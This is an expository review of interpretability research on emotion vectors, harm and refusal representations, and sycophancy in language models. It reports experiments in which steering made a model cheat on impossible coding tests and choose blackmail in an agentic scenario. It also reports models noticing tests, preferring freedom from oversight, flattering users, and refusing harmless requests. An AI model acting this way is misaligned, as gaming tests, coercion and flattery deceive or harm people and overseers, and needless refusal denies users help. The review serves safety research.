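Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotion words. For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels the emotion, without naming it. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations vary a lot in emotionally neutral text. They claim that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour, but they do not claim that it feels anything.

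Most of the measurements come from a layer about two thirds of the way up. In earlier layers, the emotion vectors reflect the emotional tone of nearby words, and in later layers they reflect more of the context. In one pair of prompts, a user writes that a marriage has been "really hard" or "really good", then describes an anniversary party in identical words. On the sentence about the party, the "happy" reading barely differed between the two prompts in the early layers but clearly differed in the later ones.

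Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, found a related order in six small open models, three of them base models. He wrote scenes that conveyed emotion without emotion words, such as a table set for two with an urn across from the one person sitting there. Probes could distinguish these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in the early layers of all six, but could identify which emotion a scene conveyed only in the middle and later layers, and somewhat less reliably. Since the base models showed the same order, a model can represent a sad event without having any of an assistant's traits.

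In eight test conversations, emotion vector readings at the last token before the assistant's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The model therefore seems to prepare an emotional tone before it writes the first word.

### Changing how the model reads an option

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether these representations affect the model's choices. They wrote 64 activities, from explaining science to helping someone commit fraud, and asked the model which it preferred in every possible pair. They compared the model's scores for the answer tokens "A" and "B" and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Admitting uncertainty had the highest rating, at 2,885, and giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack had the lowest, at 521.

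They also measured the emotion vectors on the words that described each activity. The model tended to prefer activities with stronger "blissful" readings (correlation 0.71) and weaker "hostile" readings (correlation −0.74). These correlations could arise just because pleasant activities have pleasant descriptions, so the researchers changed the readings directly.

The researchers divided the activities into two halves. They added an emotion vector to the middle-layer activations at the words describing activities in one half, but not at the words describing the other half or at the position where the model gives its answer. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously evenly matched with another would win about 77 per cent of the time after steering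 with "blissful" and about 15 per cent after steering with "hostile".

This experiment is relevant to upstream shaping because the push changed the description, which comes before the answer position in the text. The answer position could only pick up the change through attention, so the network had to use the altered description to arrive at a different choice. A push at the answer position could have raised the score of "A" directly, just as adding 5 to toy Model B's final score makes it comply. The effect also can't be stylistic, because the answer was a single letter.

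Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the readings correlated with preference about equally throughout the network. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers read the emotion from the description. Steering on the description in later layers would then come too late to influence the choice.

The researchers steered the model with 35 emotion vectors. Vectors whose activation correlated more strongly with the model's preferences without steering also raised those preferences more when added, with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the model uses the same representations when it isn't being steered. The effect seems to depend mostly on how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, and less on which emotion it is.

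Strong steering might damage the model's understanding of an activity rather than change its judgement of it. To check, the researchers asked the model to describe what it is like to defraud elderly people, while steering those words towards "blissful". With no steering or weak steering, the model declined to give any guidance on fraud. With medium steering, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity", and no later step restored the refusal. The model had evidently understood the activity and now evaluated it differently, much as Vigani's passers-by construe the same dropped banknote differently.

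At the strongest setting, the model left the fraud out of its description and wrote about brightening someone's day instead. The shifts of 212 and 303 points come from that same setting, so some of the change in preference may reflect the model no longer processing the options accurately. The medium setting gives better evidence of changed judgement, but that evidence is a few sample responses, not a measured effect.

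### Cheating, blackmail and flattery

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in situations where it might behave badly. In one set of seven programming tasks, no honest solution could pass all the tests. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only on the test cases. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent when they strongly amplified it. The same change to the "calm" vector lowered the rate of cheating from about 65 to about 10 per cent.

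One task required the model to add up lists of numbers faster than its programming language allows. Without steering, it cheated in 30 per cent of runs. Steering it moderately towards "desperate" raised this to 100 per cent, and steering it equally far the other way lowered it to zero. In the example that the researchers describe, steering towards "desperate" changed what the model decided to do without making it sound desperate. It reasoned in its usual even tone and then wrote a shortcut that checked only ten numbers in each list. Suppressing "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters, so steering can change the model's tone as well as its decisions.

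The researchers ran the blackmail scenario on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised it as a test. In one variant, the unsteered model chose blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Steering it moderately towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it to zero. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed fewer moral reservations. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect isn't simply that unpleasant emotions cause bad behaviour.

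The steering continued throughout the scenario, so it could have affected how the model read the emails or how it reasoned afterwards. A comparison of six versions of the scenario without steering gives some evidence about the reading stage. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings on the prompt, before the model had written anything. But six versions are very few, and more threatening emails could have raised both the readings and the rate of blackmail.

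Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses. Suppressing the "loving" vector mainly changed the tone, as the model rejected the belief in much the same way but more bluntly. Strengthening it changed the substance of the answer, and the model told the user that they might be painting with "extraordinary intuition".

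The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks a character's emotion at every token, even when the character isn't expressing it, but found none that worked well on ordinary text. The model seems to recompute its emotional reading repeatedly from the text, as it does its position on the Assistant Axis, rather than stay in one emotional state during a conversation.

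They did find other directions for emotions that a speaker has reason to feel but doesn't show. The one for anger responds when someone in an infuriating situation insists they are not angry. In a test with a grieving character, adding the direction for hidden sadness made him say he was fine and wanted to be alone, while subtracting the direction for ordinary sadness made him say how glad he was to have company. The model thus represents hiding a feeling differently from not having it, which resembles the difference between continence and virtue.

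### What post-training changes

Base models already contain many of these persona and emotion representations. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer base models. Steering towards the assistant end made the models complete sentences such as "My job is to" more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors also predict and change the preferences of Sonnet 4.5's base model. Post-training seems to adapt characters and emotional associations that the network has already learned from human writing.

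Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the two models' emotion readings just before the assistant's reply. Post-training had strengthened subdued emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and weakened lively ones such as "playful" and "spiteful". The differences grew from the early layers to the later ones and were nearly the same for neutral questions as for emotionally difficult ones (correlation 0.90). Because the shift hardly depends on the situation, it looks more like a change in general tone than in how the model judges particular cases.

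The base and post-trained models had mostly similar preferences among the 64 activities, but post-training sharply lowered the rank of unsafe and misaligned ones. For example, the base model preferred being free from human oversight to formatting spreadsheets, while the post-trained model strongly preferred formatting spreadsheets. The "hostile" reading barely changed on the descriptions of two such activities, going from 0.012 to 0.011 for freedom from oversight and from 0.014 to 0.015 for bioweapon instructions. This also suggests that post-training did not produce the aversion by making the model represent these activities as more hostile. The "blissful" readings fell slightly, but they fell by similar amounts on many harmless activities.

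Changing how Sonnet 4.5 reads an option can change its choice, but post-training does not appear to have created its aversion to harmful activities this way, at least not through these two emotions. The aversion may depend on some other early representation, such as one of harm itself, or on a step closer to the answer.

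## Refusal: recognising harm and deciding to decline

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and decide to decline, and it could compute these separately. The two usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake a measurement of one for a measurement of the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying models' mistakes.

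Llama 3, an open model from Meta, refuses to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an ordinary way of trading options. Models also answer some requests that they should decline. Activations on both kinds of request represent harm if they depend on whether the request is harmful, and refusal if they depend on whether the model is about to refuse.

### Two positions at the end of a message

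Zhao and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the few markers that chat software then adds to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. At both positions, attention can draw on the whole request and the model has not yet written anything. In normal use, the model predicts the first word of its reply at the final marker.

The markers also affect behaviour. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters refused 96 to 100 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests with the markers, but only 59 to 85 per cent without them. Some of the processing that leads to refusal therefore seems to happen after the request has ended.

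At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the activations over harmful requests that the model refused, and again over harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

$$s(h_\ell) = \cos(h_\ell, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Each $\mu$ is one of the two averages, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score means that a request looks more like the refused harmful ones. On average, the models' mistakes changed sides between the two positions:

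| Request | Closer group at the last token of the request | Closer group at the final marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The wording of the requests can't explain the change, because it was the same at both positions. One would expect requests to group by refusal in the top layer at the final marker, because the residual stream there has to favour either the start of a refusal or the start of an answer. It is more informative that in Llama 3 and Qwen2 they already did so in early layers. In the older Llama 2, the pattern appeared only in later layers.

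The results were less consistent for individual requests than for the averages. Zhao and colleagues also classified individual requests by their score at the last token of the request, averaged over all layers. This method correctly classified 79 to 100 per cent of the wrongly refused requests as harmless, depending on the model. Of the harmful requests that a model had answered, it classified 94 per cent as harmful for Llama 2, but only 59 per cent for Llama 3 and 55 per cent for Qwen2.

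In those two models, many of the failures may have begun with the model misreading the request. This would fit McDowell's view that a person who fails to act well does not see quite what the virtuous person sees. However, the cut-off between the two groups is somewhat arbitrary, and a better one might identify more of these requests as harmful.

### A question that reverses the usual answer

To test whether the models use these representations, the researchers used differences of means to compute a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the final marker. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models, which suggests that recognising harm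 does not always lead to refusal.

The two directions are far from parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. But both can cause refusals, so refusal rates alone do not show that they play different roles.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the model reports harm with a word that usually begins a helpful answer. They gave it a request, such as how to "kill the lights in my room", and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model was to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Without steering, it replied "No" to harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction moved its reply towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction moved the reply from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

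The harmfulness direction changed a judgement that the model could express in whatever form the task required. If it had only made the model sound more like it was refusing, it would have favoured "No". The result is good evidence that a change in how the model reads a request affects more than one kind of reply, as upstream shaping predicts.

The role of the refusal direction is less clear. Subtracting it on harmless requests tended to turn "No" into "Certainly", so it may be a direction for saying no in general rather than for refusing harmful requests specifically.

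The researchers also computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different kinds of harm. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other kinds, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The models seem to represent what kind of harm a request involves and then decline in a fairly uniform way.

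### How a later layer can change the outcome

If recognition and refusal are separate, a model might recognise harm in one layer and depend on a later one to refuse. Li and Harris (2026) found cases of this in *SafeDepth*, a study of models that skip layers to save computation. One of these models, FlexiDepth, is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that can skip any of layers 17 to 32 for a given token. On WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, skipping layers raised the rate of harmful answers from 8 per cent in the full model to 42 per cent.

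Li and Harris then made the model run its skipped layers at different stages. The table also gives results on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

| When the model ran the skipped layers | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Needless refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| While reading the request | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing the reply | 36.4% | 4.8% |
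| At both stages | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Most of the protection against harmful answers came from computation done while the model read the request. The same computation more than doubled needless refusals, but running the layers during writing as well brought these back down, so the writing stage may help a model recover from a refusal it should not have made. However, the reading stage includes the final marker, where the network computes the first word of the reply, so the results do not separate recognising harm from choosing that word.

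Li and Harris trained a separate linear probe at every layer to find out when harm becomes detectable. By layer 16 of 32, the probe's AUROC was 0.946, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful request would get a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95 per cent of the time. Of 200 harmful requests, the model still gave harmful answers to 62 that had a positive danger reading at layer 20.

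The researchers next had the model either run or skip a single later layer while reading. In one example, someone asked for a fake news report about a government disaster. The probe strongly marked the request as harmful at layer 16. The model refused when it ran layer 21 but complied when it skipped that layer. In another example, running layer 20 turned a harmful answer into a refusal.

Such reversals were rare. In cases where two automatic judges agreed, skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running one turned a single harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. The experiment shows that a later layer can determine the outcome after harm has become readable, but gives no reason to think one layer usually does. Other layers may also have compensated for the skipped one, like the backup attention heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

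Another problem is that the probe took its readings at the final input token, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by refusal and not by harm. A probe trained there to recognise harmful requests could partly be detecting an upcoming refusal, since harm and refusal usually coincide. The 62 requests that the probe read as dangerous but the model answered harmfully suggest that the probe detects more than refusal, but a probe at the last token of the request itself would have been a cleaner test.

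The layers that matter here come before the very end of the network. In a test that restored one layer at a time during reading, restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 cut the rate of harmful answers from 50 to 22 per cent, while restoring the last layer, 32, made no difference. All the percentages in this test would fit a sample of only 32 requests, so the ranking of individual layers is uncertain. Still, a mechanism that replaced a finished prediction should have depended more on the final layers.

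### Why studies of depth disagree

Other researchers found that different layers matter most. Zong and colleagues copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, and found the largest effect in layers 8 to 11. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from a tuned model into its base and also found the largest effect in the middle of the network. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) steered models that answer questions about images, and found that late layers mattered most.

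| Study | What the researchers changed | What they scored | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers | Refusals of harmful requests | Layers 8–11 of 28 or 32 |
| Chaudhury | Activations in one layer | Preference for the better of two written replies | Layer 8 of 16 |
| Li and Harris | Whether the model ran a layer while reading | Harmful answers | Layers 18 and 20 of 32 |
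| Gupta and Chakraborty | Activations along an abstention direction | Declining to answer harmless questions about images | Later layers |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing results about weights with results about activations, because copying weights does not show where in a forward pass a model decides to refuse. For example, new weights in layer 8 could help the model recognise harm and leave the decision to existing later layers. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' steering results from Llama 2 and Llama 3, in which adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 caused the most refusals.

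The evidence for layers 8 to 11 is also modest. On a test of 100 harmful requests, copying only the feed-forward weights of those layers transferred 13 refusals, while the next best block of layers transferred 11. Copying all the feed-forward weights transferred 61 refusals, compared with 8 for all the attention weights, but these models have several times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, which may explain part of the gap.

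Zong and colleagues also searched for the best combination of blocks, adding one at a time, and chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches. But in one search, no block transferred any refusals on its own, so they broke the tie by counting other safe answers. In another, five blocks tied on refusals. The two pairs of models also gave different results. In one pair, copying the second half of the network transferred 44 refusals out of 100, and copying the first half transferred 24. In the other pair, the first half did better on two of the three tests and tied on the third.

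A block's effect also depends on which other blocks are present. On the 100 requests, the best six blocks transferred 64 refusals, and adding the seventh lowered this to 61. Ranking blocks by their separate effects can therefore be misleading.

Chaudhury took 80 pairs of replies that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured how much more probability a model assigned to the higher-ranked reply. Patching activations from the tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into the base version increased this difference, most strongly in the middle layers. The difference is not a measure of refusal, and it might reflect tone or helpfulness as much as caution. The paper describes the tuned model's training inconsistently, as direct preference optimisation in one place and supervised fine-tuning in another.

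The weak effect of late patches is odd, because replacing the whole residual stream after the last layer should give the base model almost the same predictions as the tuned one. A weak effect there would mean that the two models' preferences hardly differed on these pairs, and that the strong effect in the middle came partly from combining layers of two networks that are not fully compatible. The study also tested only one pair of very small models, so it adds little evidence that refusal depends on middle layers.

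Gupta and Chakraborty studied a different behaviour, abstaining from harmless questions about images. They asked three models these questions, first normally and then with an instruction to abstain whenever the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. One of the models, Qwen3-VL, answered every question without the instruction but abstained on 28 to 56 per cent with it, depending on the set of questions. The researchers built an abstention direction from activations at the first token of the reply, after the model had read the question and the instruction. Their method was therefore better suited to finding the step that expresses a decision than to finding what led to it.

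They then subtracted this direction one layer at a time. At each layer they subtracted the full average difference between abstaining and answering, so the change was largest where the two groups were already furthest apart. This would make late layers look more important even if the decision had formed earlier.

This study does contain some of the best evidence for output filtering. On one set of everyday questions, suppressing the abstention direction in Qwen3-VL cut abstentions from 32 to 9 per cent. Correct answers rose from 63 to 81 per cent and wrong ones from 5 to 10, so the model had mostly been withholding correct answers. On a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects were in a picture, correct answers rose from 41 to 68 per cent, but wrong ones rose from 3 to 33. About half of the additional answers were wrong, as expected from guessing, so in those cases the model may have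 abstained because it lacked the answer.

The studies could all be roughly right about different steps. A model might assess harm in the first half of its layers, decide to decline slightly past the middle, and turn that decision into words near the last layer. But this order comes from combining results on different models and behaviours. Someone would have to run the same interventions on one model, with the same requests, to confirm it.

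### What post-training changes

Post-training greatly increases refusals. It could do this by making a model better at recognising harm, by changing how the model responds to harm it already recognises, or both. Du and colleagues compared directions for truthfulness and refusal before and after post-training. Their main results come from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the final instruct model.

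The truthfulness direction, computed by contrasting activations on true and false statements, barely changed between the base model and the instruct model. A probe built on the base model classified statements in the instruct model almost as accurately as the instruct model's own probe, with a gap of less than four percentage points on each of six test sets. The base model's direction also steered the instruct model between "TRUE" and "FALSE" just as well as the instruct model's own direction. The model therefore seems to learn to represent truth in pretraining and to keep that representation afterwards.

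The refusal direction did change during post-training. Du and colleagues built it by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, then added it while a model processed harmless ones. The instruct model's refusal rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent with its own direction, to 98 per cent with the supervised fine-tuned model's direction, and to only 8 per cent with the base model's direction. But the base model's direction raised the supervised fine-tuned model's refusal rate from 1 to 85 per cent. Whatever the base direction represents, the model still responds to it after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and later training largely removes this effect.

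Refusal begins before post-training, since the base model already refused 21 per cent of harmful requests. Adding the base model's refusal direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 59 per cent. Post-training seems to have strengthened and reorganised this existing tendency.

These results fit a simple account in which a model learns to understand harm in pretraining and to refuse in post-training. But the difference between the base and instruct models' directions could also come from the method. A base model answers most harmful requests, so contrasting them with harmless ones may mainly pick out harm, or just the subject matter. The instruct model refuses nearly all harmful requests, so the same contrast also picks out refusal. The two directions would then differ even if the model's recognition of harm had stayed the same. Comparing the two models' harmfulness directions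 at the last token of the request would help to settle this.

The Tylenol comparison in Claude suggests that post-training can also change how a model processes the user's message as it reads it, since "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared at the user's words only in the post-trained model. A base model may still know enough to recognise an overdose but not use that knowledge at that point in the message. If so, post-training could change when a model makes an assessment without changing the direction that represents it.

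### The first few words of the answer

In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training can take a shortcut, which they called shallow safety alignment. According to Li and Harris's summary, they found that the effect of this training can be concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. "Shallow" here refers to distance into the text, not layers of the network.

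Their finding doesn't establish that refusal is a late filter, because the model could have decided to refuse either while reading the request or in the last layer before the first word. Once a reply begins "I can't help with", even a base model is likely to continue it as a refusal, as such text usually does. A post-trained model will therefore differ from its base mostly in the opening words, wherever it decided to refuse.

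Later results suggest that at least the recognition of harm happens while the model reads the request. Zhao and colleagues found a representation of harm at the last token of the request, before the model began its reply. In FlexiDepth, running the skipped layers during reading prevented most of the harmful answers. The same experiment also supports part of the earlier finding. Running those layers only while the model wrote its reply reduced harmful answers by five percentage points, so the upper half of the network apparently did little to correct a bad reply once it had begun.

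### Between shaping and filtering

Early recognition of harm is compatible with both designs, since toy Models A and B share the same harm signal. The reply-inversion test also shows that the signal affects a judgement about the request. None of these experiments on harmful requests measured whether the model was also forming a harmful answer, which a filter would have to block.

The later step, deciding to decline, takes place before the reply begins, and in Llama 3 it depends on layers just above the middle of the network, so it does not look much like a filter on a finished response. It also isn't simply part of reading the request correctly, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, as research on how people defeat refusals has also found. In these models, sensitivity to harm is therefore at most one part of refusing, whereas McDowell held that sensitivity to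 what the situation requires is the whole of a virtue. A model that recognises harm and complies anyway is closer to Aristotle's incontinent person, who knows that an act is wrong but does it anyway.

Needless refusals are the clearest sign that the decision to decline can operate independently of recognising harm. Llama 3 refuses the question about strangling options, even though its activations at the end of such questions usually group them with harmless requests. Something else must trigger the refusal, and the violent verb is the obvious candidate.

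Another case from Li and Harris suggests that a model can be made to voice a refusal without changing how it understands the task. They asked the model for a tutorial teaching developers to find and repair flaws in login systems. At layer 16, they replaced the activation at the final input token with one from a request to teach attackers to exploit such flaws. The model then said it was "not capable of providing tutorials", but went on to outline how developers could make the repairs. A random replacement of the same size did not have this effect. If the inserted activation had changed the model's understanding of the task, the outline should have been about attacks, or missing. This is a single example, and repeating the test on many pairs of requests would show whether models often begin to decline while still preparing to help.

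## Agreeing with the user: changed judgement or late override

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but they mostly try to train sycophancy out. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. With output filtering, the correct answer would form first and a late step would replace it with the user's, whereas with upstream shaping the correct answer would never become the leading candidate. Similarly, a guest who hears the host name the wrong capital may nod while knowing the host is wrong, or may come to believe the host.

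### A preference that turns in the upper layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open models with about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. In the plain version, a model saw only the question and four options. In the opinion version, the user added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option chosen at random. The models picked the user's option on 63.7 per cent of questions on average, with a range of 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. These figures include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway.

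The researchers then followed the answer through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with the logit lens. This method applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream of an earlier layer, and so gives the scores the network would produce if it stopped there. At each layer they rescaled the score $l_x$ of each option $x$:

$$\text{preference}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{lowest}}}{l_{\text{highest}} - l_{\text{lowest}}}$$

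Here $l_{\text{lowest}}$ and $l_{\text{highest}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four options' scores at that layer, so the highest-scoring option gets 1 and the lowest-scoring gets 0. If options A to D scored 2, 6, 3 and 4, option D would get (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5.

In Llama's first ten layers, neither the correct option nor the user's stood out in either version. The two versions separated between layers 16 and 19. In the plain version the correct answer rose, while in the opinion version the user's option rose and the correct one never gained a clear lead. In Qwen, the shift came at layer 22. These curves fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' description of opinions overriding what a model has learned, because in an override the correct answer would lead for a while before falling behind.

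Wang and colleagues also compared the full next-token predictions from the two versions using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence stayed close to zero until the last layers, rising only after the preference had turned. From this they infer that sycophancy has two stages, a shift in preference and then a deeper change in the model's representations. The inference is doubtful because they calculated the divergence from the logit lens, which registers only differences that the unembedding matrix can already decode. The two versions may therefore have differed in the middle layers without the divergence rising.

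Next they used activation patching at the layer where the divergence was greatest. Inserting activations from the plain version into the opinion version cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36 per cent. The reverse patch raised agreement on plain questions to 47 per cent. Qwen's answers moved in the same directions. For Llama this was layer 32, the last in the network, so the patch probably transferred a finished answer and doesn't show where that answer came from. The 47 per cent is consistent with this, because Llama agreed with users on 46 to 49 per cent of questions when they stated both an opinion and their level of expertise.

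### Where the opinion enters

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated how a model takes in the user's opinion from how it produces its answer. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they kept only science questions that it answered correctly on its own, even with the options rearranged, but got wrong when the user named a wrong option.

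Suppose the correct answer is D, helium, and the user says it is B, hydrogen. Chen and colleagues added a version with no opinion and with the labels B and D swapped. The model answers B here too, but correctly, because B now stands for helium. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the user's opinion from the effects of any change of answer.

They patched the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time, from the plain run into each of the altered runs. Then they measured how far the original answer came back:

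$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score of the letter the model chose in the plain run minus the score of the letter it chose in the altered run. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain run, −4 in the altered run and 0 after patching, recovery is 0.5.

In Llama, recovery in the relabelled version stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, so the model starts retrieving its answer at about that layer. In the opinion version, recovery began to rise around layer 12. By then the last position already held something that would push the model towards the user's answer, although the four options still looked about equally likely under the logit lens. The turn that Wang and colleagues saw near layer 19 therefore has an earlier cause that their method could not detect.

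Chen and colleagues traced this cause to a small set of attention heads below layer 17, which they call opinion heads. Probes could read the user's option from the output of these heads much better than the correct option. In Llama, patching just four of them from the plain run reduced agreement on the selected questions from 100 to 13.5 per cent. Disabling a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the user gave a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads, and patching the top ten left agreement at 18.6 and 23.0 per cent.

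The heads do more than copy a letter. Chen and colleagues tried trivia questions without options, conversations in which the user objected after the model had answered, and opinions that described an option without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. In each test, eight of Llama's ten strongest heads were the same as before.

It is less clear whether the opinion changes what the model takes to be true. The researchers moved the outputs of individual heads from one trivia question into an unrelated one. An opinion head's output raised the probability of the original question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as an answer-retrieving head's output did. Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads mostly carry a pointer, something like "the option this user prefers", which means little outside its own prompt. The pointer acts upstream,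 before the model has retrieved an answer, and influences which option it retrieves. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the model has found a reason to think hydrogen is correct.

Comparison with the base model also suggests that post-training strengthened an early influence the network had learned from text, rather than adding a late step that swaps answers. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in base Llama are also among the ten strongest after post-training. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on the recovery scale, but left that of the heads that retrieve answers almost unchanged, at 0.117 and 0.118. For this comparison, the researchers had to state the opinion as a bare "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no settled notion of a user.

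A user can also challenge a model without proposing an answer, by asking "Are you sure?" Llama then abandoned a correct answer on 38.6 per cent of questions, Mistral on 10.7 per cent and Gemma on 0.8 per cent. In Llama, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the others carried the model's original answer, and patching suggested that they suppressed it. This result is the closest of these to an override, because the correct answer is present but suppressed. However, these heads are in earlier layers than those where the model retrieves its new answer, and the old answer is available to them because the model has already written it in the conversation.

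### The user's word as evidence

Changing an answer because of what a user says can be reasonable, since users sometimes have information that the model lacks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy about facts is a flaw in this useful ability, in which the model treats the user's claim as evidence but gives it too much weight. That would make sycophancy a mistaken judgement rather than an attempt to win approval that leaves the judgement unchanged.

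The models tested were GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. They were given exam questions they had answered correctly, each with an added sentence in which the user or another source endorsed a tempting wrong option. The models followed credible outside sources, such as experts and textbooks, far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user more often than a friend or a stranger. They also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 per cent. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

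If a model agrees in order to please, it should agree more when the user will see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions. They checked separately that the models had understood the arrangement and could act on it. This is good evidence against a filter that substitutes a pleasing answer when the user will see it, but weaker evidence against a filter that training has made habitual, which might operate for any audience.

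Wang and colleagues concluded that models do not represent expertise, which seems to conflict with this account. They found that whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed agreement by less than 4 percentage points in six of the seven models and by about 7 in the other. But when opinions were attributed to someone else, all four instruction-tuned models followed an expert more often than a beginner, by 6 to 11 points, while the three base models showed no consistent pattern. Perhaps post-trained models take some account of expertise when a prompt says a third party has it and discount it when users claim it for themselves.

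Shapira and colleagues also looked for shared machinery in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took 512 sycophantic answers from each model and estimated, for every weight $w$, how much less likely those answers would become if the weight were zero:

$$S(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right]$$

The loss $\ell$ is high when the model gives an answer low probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the 512 answers. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 would score 0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1. The researchers protected weights that mattered for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-ranked remaining weights, about one in ten million, to zero.

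Sycophancy fell, even with new questions and new wordings, and the models performed about as well as before on reading, factual knowledge and coding. But they became less willing to accept correction from experts, textbooks and tools, including when their first answer had been wrong. The examples used to pick the weights contained no such sources. When the researchers selected weights again using only answers that followed reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original set. When they repeated the original selection with fresh samples of sycophantic answers, 70 to 85 per cent matched.

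The overlap is hard to explain if a user's opinion works entirely through separate machinery, though some of the machinery may be separate. Like the weight-copying studies of refusal, the experiment doesn't show where in a forward pass the weights take effect. They might act in the opinion heads, which would then respond to anyone's assertion, or in a later stage that compares all the options. Patching those heads on a prompt that cites a textbook instead of the user would help distinguish these possibilities.

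A model can therefore look honest because it rarely changes its answers. In a set where half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. System prompts that warned models only against deferring to the user lowered both kinds of updating.

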